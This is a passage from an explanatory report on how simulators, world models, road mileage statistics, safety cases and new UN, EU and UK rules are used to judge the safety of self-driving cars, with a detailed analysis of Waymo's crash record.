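In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show that a planner can drive worse in closed loop even as its open-loop score improves. They adapted a released planner to a new car and city, then trained it further to raise its open-loop score. The score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed loop the success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and the collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The open-loop score covers the whole planned path, so a small speed error at the start barely changes it. In closed loop, the car drives only the start of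 each plan before planning again, so it repeats that error every time.

When Zhu and colleagues trained the planner on the results of this repeated planning, its success rate rose to 95.2%. These closed-loop figures show that the two kinds of test can disagree, but they come from a video world model, so a developer needs real driving to find out which test is right.

### Three claims about a simulator

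A developer can make three different claims about a simulator:

- Ranking: it puts policies in the right order, from best to worst.
- Rates: it predicts how often each policy would fail on the road.
- Discovery: it finds failures that nobody knew about.

A simulator that doubles every policy's failure rate still ranks the policies correctly. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two versions, but a safety case also has to show that the better version is safe enough.

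A failure that first appears in simulation and then happens on a test track is a useful finding, even if the simulator predicts failure rates poorly. Treating a simulation with no failures as evidence of safety requires much more, because the simulator would have to reveal nearly all the failures that matter.

### Six versions of Xiaomi's policy

The most direct evidence on whether a world model can rank driving policies correctly comes from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, published in November 2026. Xiaomi's team tested six versions of its driving policy in the world model and in real cars. The correlation between the two sets of results was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late deceleration. The team reports that the world model ranked the six versions in the same order as the real-car tests.

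A correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 to 1. A negative r means that versions with higher simulated scores tended to have lower real ones. If both scores counted failures, the simulator would have ranked the versions roughly backwards. The team does not name the two quantities, but the rankings match, so a higher number is probably better for one and worse for the other. One may be a performance score and the other a count of faults.

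With only six versions, the correlation is very uncertain. The usual method for estimating its range converts r to

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n versions. Ignoring the sign, an r of 0.88 gives a z of 1.376, and six versions give a standard error of 0.577. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.24 to 2.51, which converts back to a correlation between 0.24 and 0.99. For late deceleration, the interval is 0.09 to 0.98. These results are compatible with both an excellent simulator and a poor one. It would take about 18 versions to raise the lower limit for lane changes to 0.7, and about 53 to raise it to 0.8.

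The matching order is stronger evidence than these intervals suggest, since six versions can be ordered in 720 ways. But if each version was better than the last, any test that detected general progress would have produced the right order. A harder test would include a version that had improved at changing lanes but become worse at braking. The team also presents the two faults as examples, so the results for other faults may be weaker.

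### Evidence from robots

Driving has few comparisons like Xiaomi's. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies stop at simulation, replayed recordings or scaled-down vehicles. Robot arms are easier to test because a failed attempt usually results in nothing worse than a dropped object.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight robot policies that already had real-world scores on RoboArena, a shared benchmark. Each simulation started from the first images of a real trial, the policy acted in the world model for 30 seconds, and an AI model scored the video. Over 4,186 runs, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989. The comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end GPU, or about three hours of computing for each hour of simulated activity.

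Runway, which develops video models, also tested eight policies from RoboArena trials. About ten people graded each of 1,450 simulated runs, and the correlation was 0.95. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation, with intervals calculated using the same formula.

| Test | Policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, late deceleration | 6 | 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.98 |
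| Xiaomi, hazardous lane changes | 6 | 0.88 | 0.24 to 0.99 |
| Runway, robots | 8 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Jeon and colleagues, robots | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |

The robot results are good evidence that a world model can rank policies, but they are not independent, because both rely on RoboArena. Policies are also easier to rank when they differ widely in ability, but successive versions of one driving policy may differ only slightly.

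The scoring method also affected the ranking. The AI judge in RoboWorld gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 5, so a policy could earn points if it picked up the right object and the world model then made the object disappear. When Jeon and colleagues used pass or fail instead, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. With eight policies, that is roughly the difference between swapping one pair of neighbouring policies in the ranking and swapping three. The correlation with real scores also improved as they ran more trials.

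They then edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The simulated scores still correlated at 0.970 with the original RoboArena scores. That shows the ranking was stable, but not that it was right for those places, because nobody had tested the real robots there.

### Why rates are harder than rankings

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team compared simulated and real success rates for eight versions of a policy, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. For one policy, it also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would do more harm than a new background, and that stray toys on the table would do the least.

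*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that the world model rated policies too low when their actions resembled the training data and too high when they did not. Rating a policy too high is the dangerous error in driving, because a policy that does something unusual may look safer than it is. A few real tests could easily correct a constant error in the rates, but when the error depends on the policy's actions, a correction based on an old version of the driving system may be wrong for a new one that drives differently.

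Success rates measured on the real system are uncertain too. *SC3-Eval* (2026) ran seven versions of a robot policy from 36 or 37 matched starting positions, both on the physical robot and in the world model. If a policy succeeds half the time, 36 real attempts measure its success rate only to within about 16 percentage points. Serious failures in driving are much rarer than that, so measuring their rate takes far more tests.

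Wayve says early studies show that results from GAIA-3 tests closely match those from real driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. To support a safety case, the company would need to show how close the match is for each kind of failure.

### Finding failures nobody knew about

The Google DeepMind team also used its world model to look for unsafe behaviour. The team generated tabletop scenes with a hazard and let the policy act in them. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on instruction with scissors still lying on it. The team then staged both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

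This is good evidence that a world model can reveal real failures before anyone sees them on hardware. But the team reports only examples. It doesn't report how many predicted failures never occurred on the real robot, or how many real failures the simulator missed. Without the number of missed failures, a developer can't know how much to trust a simulated test that finds none.

*StressDream* (2026) makes the search more efficient for driving by steering a world model towards an event that the tester describes, while trying to keep the video plausible. In 100 safety-critical scenes and 200 in which a collision was imminent, it produced the described events more effectively than generating many random videos with the same amount of computation and keeping the best. The tester still has to think of the event, and the evaluation covered only the generated videos. Steering also makes the event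 more common than it would be on the road, so the share of steered runs that fail does not measure how often the driving system would fail there.

### How simulation can replace some real tests

Even a simulator with inaccurate rates can reduce the amount of real testing needed, through a statistical method called a control variate. The developer tests the car in a random sample of real scenarios, and simulates both those scenarios and many more of the same kind.

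Suppose a car brakes late in 12% of 200 real tests. The simulator shows late braking in 15% of the same 200 scenarios, but in only 11% of 10,000 others. The 200 were apparently harder than usual, so the estimate should come down:

12% − β · (15% − 11%)

where β is how much the real result tends to change when the simulated result changes by one unit. If β is 0.9, the estimate is 8.4%. A simulator that adds two percentage points to every rate would raise both the 15% and the 11%, so its error would cancel out.

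With n paired tests and k additional simulations, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − [k / (k + n)] · r²

Here r is the correlation between real and simulated results across scenarios. With enough simulations, the factor approaches 1 − r². If r is 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so the developer needs about a fifth as many real tests for the same precision. If r is 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so the developer still needs three quarters as many.

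*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to NVIDIA's real driving data. It paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulations and added 781 more simulations. This estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 real drives alone, nearly six times as many. The scenario-level correlation was 0.995, so running more simulations would have further reduced the number of real drives needed.

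The correlation may be so high partly because the scene largely determines the distance. If a road is lined with parked cars, both the real car and the simulated one will pass close to them. The correlation could be much lower for results that depend on how other drivers react. The simulator, which NVIDIA identifies as AlpaSim, also reconstructed recorded scenes instead of generating new ones. The same formula applies to a generative world model, but its developer would have to measure r again.

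The method saves almost no real tests without a useful simulator. For a four-legged robot, r was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues used 50 of their 200 paired tests to train a network that predicted real results from simulated ones, which raised r to 0.62. By their formula, 145 real tests would then be enough instead of 200, but the 50 used for training bring the total to 195.

The method also requires random sampling. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a closely related technique to robot arms and chooses the scenarios for real trials at random for this reason. Luo and colleagues warn that driving datasets often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations. If a developer picks the hardest scenarios for real tests and compares them with ordinary simulations, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many simulations the developer runs.

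### Why Xiaomi's correlation does not fit the formula

The formula requires a correlation across scenarios for one policy. Xiaomi's 0.88 is a correlation across versions of a policy, so the factor of 0.23 it gives in the formula doesn't show that the company needs less than a quarter of its real tests.

Suppose three versions of a driving system fail in 2%, 4% and 6% of scenarios, both on the road and in simulation. The correlation across versions is perfect. But if the scenarios each version fails in simulation are unrelated to those it fails on the road, the correlation across scenarios is zero. The simulator ranks the versions correctly but doesn't help predict which scenarios they will fail on the road, so testers can't use it to skip any real tests.

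The reverse can happen too. A simulator's results might closely match one version's real results from scenario to scenario but understate the problems caused by another version's habits, and so rank the two wrongly.

The right correlation is also hard to achieve for crashes. When failures are rare and each test either passes or fails, r is approximately

r ≈ √(recall × precision)

Recall is the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, and precision is the share of simulated failures that are real. In the earlier example of rare crashes, recall was 86% but precision was only about 0.85%. That gives an r of about 0.09, so the model would save less than 1% of the real tests.

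If none of the real tests ends in a crash, the developer can't estimate this correlation. Control variates therefore work best for quantities that can be measured on every drive, such as distances and braking. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and may not capture the rare failures that matter for safety.

### When simulator and policy share blind spots

Engineers normally test an unproven driving policy in a simulator they already trust. But a world model is a learned system, like the policy, so it needs testing too. The two may also have learned from the same data. Xiaomi, for example, trained its world model partly on recordings from its own fleet.

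Critics can therefore object that the test is circular. Suppose neither the policy nor the world model has seen an overturned trailer. The policy would not recognise one, and the world model might never generate one or might turn it into an ordinary lorry. The policy would then pass every simulated test and still fail on the road. Survivorship bias is another blind spot that the two systems can share.

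If a simulator and a driving policy share training data, the simulator may miss the situations that the policy handles badly, and its overall accuracy may not show this. A simulator that misses 10% of dangerous situations would still reveal 90% of the policy's failures if its misses were unrelated to the policy's weaknesses. If shared data made it miss 60% of the situations that the policy handles badly, it would reveal only 40% of the failures, with the same overall accuracy. A correlation between simulated and real failure rates across policy versions would not expose the problem either. If every version fails in the same situations that the simulator misses, those failures add about the same amount to each version's real failure rate, and adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged.

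The test is even less independent when the policy also trains in the simulator. Xiaomi's team trained a policy by trial and error in its world model, then tested it on 1,000 other scenes simulated with the same model. The policy had 4 collisions (0.4%), compared with 12 (1.2%) for the best earlier policy in the comparison, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the improvement is real in simulation, it may partly reflect the model exploitation described earlier. XPeng's road testers noticed better driving after similar training, but *X-World 1.6* gives no figures.

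### Breaking the circle

Paired real tests expose common failures that the simulator misses, but they do little to expose rare ones. A failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 scenarios has a 98.6% chance of not appearing in 138 real tests.

For those, developers can use real incidents held out of the training data for both the policy and the world model. They would rerun each incident in the simulator with the driving software the car was using at the time, as suggested earlier for the San Antonio flood, and see whether the software failed again. The test should also include near misses, to check whether the simulator produces failures that didn't happen. If the simulator reproduced 29 failures out of 29, the developer could be 95% confident that it reproduces at least 90% of failures like those. The test doesn't cover hazards that no car has encountered.

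Keeping test data separate from training data takes care. In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several released models on 1,024 robot recordings, 1,015 of which were in one model's training set. They disclosed the overlap and did not treat the comparison as a controlled test on unseen data.

A second simulator can also catch failures that the first one misses. If each independently misses 30% of failures, only 9% go undetected, but the figure could stay close to 30% if both learned from the same logs. A simulator with hand-written physics may therefore add more than another video model trained on the same fleet's data. However, *LaWanle* excludes tests in CARLA, one such simulator, because policies can overfit to its computer-generated images and small number of scripted scenes.

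Developers can make the other parts of the test independent too. Hu and colleagues, who trained simulated drivers to react like those in driving logs, tested their system on 288 difficult scenes with an existing planner that they never retrained. They also used a separate AI model, which they had not used in training, to judge whether brake lights and indicators were correct. This stops a system from grading itself, but two AI models can still make the same mistakes.

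Outsiders can't judge any of this unless the developer publishes a credibility assessment. It would state what the simulator is for, under which conditions the developer has compared it with real driving, and how large the errors were for each kind of failure. The developer would have to update it whenever the world model or the policy changed enough to make the old comparisons doubtful.

Some of this work has begun. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a method that the university developed with Wayve and presented to a United Nations body. The method assesses the datasets used for self-driving vehicles, not the simulators. Another Warwick and Wayve project, DriveSafeSim, aims to validate generative world models for safety testing, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

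An assessment would be most useful where it showed gaps. For instance, if a developer had never compared its simulator with real flood water, a successful run through a simulated flood should count for almost nothing in the safety case.

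## Proving reliability on real roads

The simulator comparisons described so far all depend on a record of how cars behave on real roads. That record can also show whether a self-driving car is reliable, but only after someone defines "reliable".

### Three meanings of reliable

A self-driving car could be judged reliable if it crashes less often than the average human driver, if it drives at least as well as a careful and competent one, or if it is free of unreasonable risk. Each standard requires different evidence.

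The most direct test is to compare a self-driving car's crashes per mile with the average driver's. But that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could pass and still drive worse than most sober, attentive people.

Nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Engineers have to compare the car with these drivers one situation at a time. They take a conflict, such as a child running into the road, model what an attentive driver would have done, and check whether the car does at least as well. Waymo calls its model of such a driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Most of this work happens in simulation, because the same emergency can't happen twice on a real street.

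Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on particular hazards as well as total harm. Few people would call the risk reasonable if a fleet caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers but regularly failed to notice people in wheelchairs. Similarly, Waymo's recall over stopped school buses came when the company was already reporting far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. To show that its fleet poses no unreasonable risk, a developer has to list the hazards and show what keeps each one under control.

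New United Nations rules combine the last two standards. A system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

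e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

In 2023, US roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher.

The human rate has fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025, and the 2025 rate raises the requirement to about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, although first-quarter rates tend to be lower than full-year rates.

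Each fatal crash increases the distance the fleet must drive to prove its reliability. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 after one fatal crash, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three. Measured against a human rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, the fleet would need about 430, 570 or 700 million miles respectively.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that a record with no deaths would require. But the fleet has been in fatal crashes, and a count that ignores fault has to include them. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

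The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for a robotaxi fleet. It measures deaths per mile, while a fleet counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles, and each vehicle's record would include the crash. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

### RAND's larger numbers

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support different claims about their safety. They used the 2013 rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. Showing that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

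Measuring a death rate takes much longer. A fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths before chance variation was small enough to estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

Their third question was how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If λₕ is the human rate and λₐ is the fleet's true rate, the distance is

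n = λₐ · [(z₁ + z₂) / (λₕ − λₐ)]²

where z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on how likely the test should be to detect a real improvement. For a fleet that is 20% safer, 5 billion miles gives an even chance of detecting it and 11 billion gives an 80% chance. The difference between the two rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely hard to prove. A fleet that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

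A much safer fleet could prove its case in fewer miles than these billions, which are often quoted as if they applied to any self-driving car. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 80% below the current human rate of 1.10. In 572 million miles it would have 1.3 fatal crashes on average, and it would have about an 87% chance of passing the test by having two or fewer. (This calculation uses exact probabilities because RAND's formula is unreliable when so few deaths are expected.) Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so a single company could now drive that distance.

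Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still stands, however, because they asked whether test driving could prove a car safe before its release, and Waymo could accumulate its mileage only by putting the cars into service. They also note that their figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and further improvements in human-driven cars would keep raising the standard.

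Less severe crashes are more common, so showing a reduction in them takes far less driving. By the same method, about 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and Waymo has driven more than that.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash count with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The expected and actual counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

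| Outcome, 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crashes involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
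| Injury crashes involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crashes involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

Chance can't explain these differences. Even the least favourable end of the interval for serious crashes is an 85% reduction. The reduction in serious crashes has also been stable as the fleet has grown. It was 92% in Waymo's analysis of 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million miles in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The later totals include the earlier miles, so these results are not independent.

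The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. In front-to-rear crashes the reduction was much smaller, from 169 to 88, and this type accounts for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. One possible reason is that a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind, but Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault.

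Fatal crashes count towards the totals, but Waymo doesn't report a separate fatality rate because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It points instead to a simulation study of fatal crashes caused by human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the view that Waymo's cars will also have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, but the study can't include deaths that a self-driving car might cause in ways human drivers don't.

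### How Waymo built the human benchmark

A fair human benchmark is hard to construct. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because crash rates vary widely between places. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the human benchmark is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

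Many crashes by human drivers never appear in police records, while Waymo has to report even slight contact. The human benchmark for injury crashes therefore includes a correction for the 32% that police records are assumed to miss, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious-injury and airbag-deployment crashes have no such correction, so they probably understate Waymo's reductions.

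Comparisons can also mislead if they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one in 200. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis.

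The crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires, and Waymo publishes the mileage and the list of cases, so others can repeat the calculation. The method also appears in peer-reviewed papers, although Waymo staff wrote much of that work. For outsiders, the weakest category is serious injuries, which relies on police reports that Waymo has to request. A case counts as unknown until its report arrives. With only 3 confirmed cases, a few late reports could change the percentage noticeably, but even 3 more confirmed cases would leave a reduction of 90%.

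### Objections and Waymo's replies

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Several gaps are easy to identify, and some matter more than others.

Drunk drivers and old cars make the human average worse. Waymo cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, that covered claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo says it can't make the same comparison with sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But even if removing impaired drivers halved the expected number of serious crashes to 29, Waymo's 3 would still be about 90% fewer.

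Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so there may be nobody inside to hurt in a crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes. This rules out empty seats as the main explanation for the drop in injury crashes.

The count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a robotaxi stops in a live lane and a driver swerves round it into a cyclist, the crash won't appear in the comparison. Waymo excludes these cases to match police data, which don't count untouched vehicles either. But self-driving cars may stop in odd places more often than human drivers do, in which case the rule would leave out more harm on Waymo's side. Waymo could help by publishing these cases separately.

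A crash record also captures little of the dangerous behaviour that happens to cause no harm. A car that passes a school bus with flashing lights, or drives into a closed construction zone, adds nothing to the injury count unless it hits someone. Such events matter under the standard of unreasonable risk even when nobody is hurt.

Waymo's cars have still had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. These objections limit how far that finding generalizes, but none of them overturns it.

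### Tesla and the Chinese operators

No other operator publishes a comparison as detailed as Waymo's. Tesla's best-known figures are for customers' cars in which a person supervises the software and can take over, so they don't measure how often the software would crash alone. Tesla also files federal crash reports for its robotaxis, but through 2025 it asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of what happened, so outsiders could not judge those crashes as they can Waymo's.

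Tesla expresses its record as miles between crashes. Waymo argues against that format because equal gains in distance can represent very different gains in safety. Improving from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the crash rate. Improving from 750,000 to 1 million adds the same distance but cuts the rate by only a quarter.

Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go mainly publish ride counts, distances driven and the number of cities they serve. Driving long distances without a widely reported disaster is weak evidence of safety. To calculate a comparable crash rate, an analyst would need a record of every crash above a stated severity, the driverless mileage in each city, and a human crash rate for the same streets.

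### What mileage leaves open

#### Software updates

The formula 3/n assumes that the same system drove all n miles, but each software update changes the system. Suppose an update adds a fault that causes one death per 50 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The fleet would have to drive 150 million miles, which would take about nine months at Waymo's recent pace, before there was a 95% chance that the fault had caused even one death.

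Waymo combines all its software versions in one crash record and notes that studies of other safety technologies do the same. Splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes per version to draw conclusions from. Waymo instead justifies each new release with the tests it runs beforehand. The combined record is useful evidence that this process has worked well so far, but weaker evidence that any particular update is safe.

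#### New cities and weather

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. But average human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time, so the result is compatible with Waymo driving no better than average. Less severe crashes are more informative because they are common enough for a meaningful comparison, and Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes there.

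The five areas in the record have almost no snow, so it contains very little evidence about driving in snow. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a comparison. At higher speeds, cars crash less often per mile but hit harder, so a low injury rate on city streets may not hold on freeways.

#### Faults that affect the whole fleet

Human drivers make mostly unrelated mistakes, but every car in a fleet may make the same mistake in the same conditions. The number of independent tests is then closer to the number of storms, power cuts or map errors than to the number of miles driven. Suppose a condition affects the whole fleet once every five years on average and causes 20 serious crashes each time. That averages 4 crashes a year, but a two-year record has a 67% chance of containing none of them. Doubling the number of cars would double the miles driven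 but would not make the condition any more likely to occur in those two years.

#### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker when the software has trouble interpreting a situation. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The crash record is a fair measure of the whole service, including the remote workers, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform without timely help.

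Help is most likely to run short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped in the street. Waymo later said a surge of requests to its staff had caused delays. An operator could test for this by delaying or cutting off assistance in simulation and on a closed track.

### Safety cases

Because mileage leaves many safety questions unanswered, developers and regulators increasingly rely on safety cases. The US standard UL 4600, written mainly by Koopman and first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a self-driving product should cover. Under UL 4600, developers state their claims, support each with an argument and evidence, and have independent assessors look for gaps. The standard doesn't prescribe a crash rate or a list of driving tests.

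For flood water, the top claim might be that the car doesn't enter water deep enough to disable it. This depends on three narrower claims: that the car detects standing water, that it estimates the depth or assumes the water is too deep, and that it stops in time. Each needs its own evidence. Recordings could support the claim about detection, and track tests could support the one about stopping. If the evidence about depth came from a world model, the developer would also have to show that the model's simulated sensor readings of water resemble real ones.

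A safety case can also use road miles more efficiently by breaking the risk into parts:

R = Σ eᵢ · fᵢ · sᵢ

Here eᵢ is how many times per mile the car meets situation i, fᵢ is the chance that it crashes in that situation, and sᵢ is the chance that the crash kills someone. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 10,000 miles, the car hits 1 in 10,000 of these pedestrians, and 1 in 20 of those collisions is fatal. This situation then causes one death per 2 billion miles, a rate no developer could measure directly.

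Ten million miles of driving would include 1,000 encounters, enough to measure the encounter rate to within about 6%. Showing that the car hits no more than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision, which would require 300 million miles on the road or 30,000 simulated runs.

The saving is large, but the risk estimate can be too low. If the simulator shows only half of the collisions that would really happen, the true risk is twice the estimate. The sum also covers only the situations on the developer's list, so it leaves out unforeseen hazards. UL 4600 therefore calls for developers to keep monitoring after release whether their claims still hold. If pedestrians step into the road three times as often in a new city, the developer has to revise the safety argument before anyone is hurt.

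The main weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes them. A long, well-organised document can rest on a poor assumption, and an assessor who sees only the evidence the developer selected may miss it. Public crash data provide an outside check, which is one reason to want them alongside a safety case.

### Independent checks in the car

Another way to rely less on any one model is to have a second system check its decisions while the car is moving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

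Some of these checks don't depend on a world model. For example, whether a car can stop before an obstacle depends on its speed, its distance from the obstacle and how hard it can brake, all of which engineers can measure on a track. If the driving policy has learned a bad habit in simulation, such a check can catch the resulting plan even though the simulator didn't reveal the habit.

Like a simulator, the layer helps less if it shares blind spots with the driving policy. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous path once every million miles and the layer blocks 99% of them. If the layer's misses are independent of the policy's mistakes, one dangerous path gets through every 100 million miles. But suppose 10% of the dangerous paths arise because the car failed to detect an object, and the layer relies on the same detections. It can't block any of those, so a dangerous path gets through about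 every 9 million miles, even if the layer still blocks 99% of the others.

Waymo's layer is partly learned, so it needs testing too. It must also avoid blocking safe paths, since sudden braking for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. For a hazard like flood water, a physical limit is useful only if the layer has a reliable estimate of the depth.

Waymo also uses a system it calls the Critic to review completed driving, both on real roads and in tens of billions of simulated miles. The Critic reports unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving to the engineers. Waymo says that without such a critic, its driving system would risk "grading its own homework". A critic from the same company is less independent than an outside assessor, but it can review far more driving.

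### What the rules require in late 2026

#### United Nations

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data in the vehicle, and monitor and report on its performance after release. They must support their claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

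Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes the safety case as the draft's central element. The draft sets no numerical targets; for instance, it states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but gives no acceptable crash rate. This lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but two regulators could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

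The rules let manufacturers use simulation as evidence only if their virtual tools meet credibility criteria, and regulators can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. A proposal of 10 June, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a generative world model, an accurate list of limitations would have to include the failures described in earlier sections, such as leaving out crashes.

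The new rules consist of two legal texts. One is a global technical regulation, which countries decide whether to put into their own law. The other, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation, so it was not yet in force in early December. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

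Even then, the regulation won't automatically approve driverless vehicles for public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It also excludes driver-assistance systems, which a human driver has to supervise, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

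#### European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, including a procedure for assessing the credibility of virtual tests. A footnote also includes a rare numerical target, suggesting that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million. A fleet would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show from mileage alone that it meets this target, so manufacturers would have to rely heavily on simulation and other evidence.

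Approvals under the small-series scheme are limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted that limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking. These systems can't exceed 30 km/h, and the regulation prescribes tests such as placing a small object behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. A short list of physical tests can cover a car park reasonably well but could not cover a city.

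#### United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases Great Britain's standard for automated vehicles on careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. The Act doesn't specify how much of the evidence may come from simulation, and leaves such matters to more detailed rules.

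#### United States

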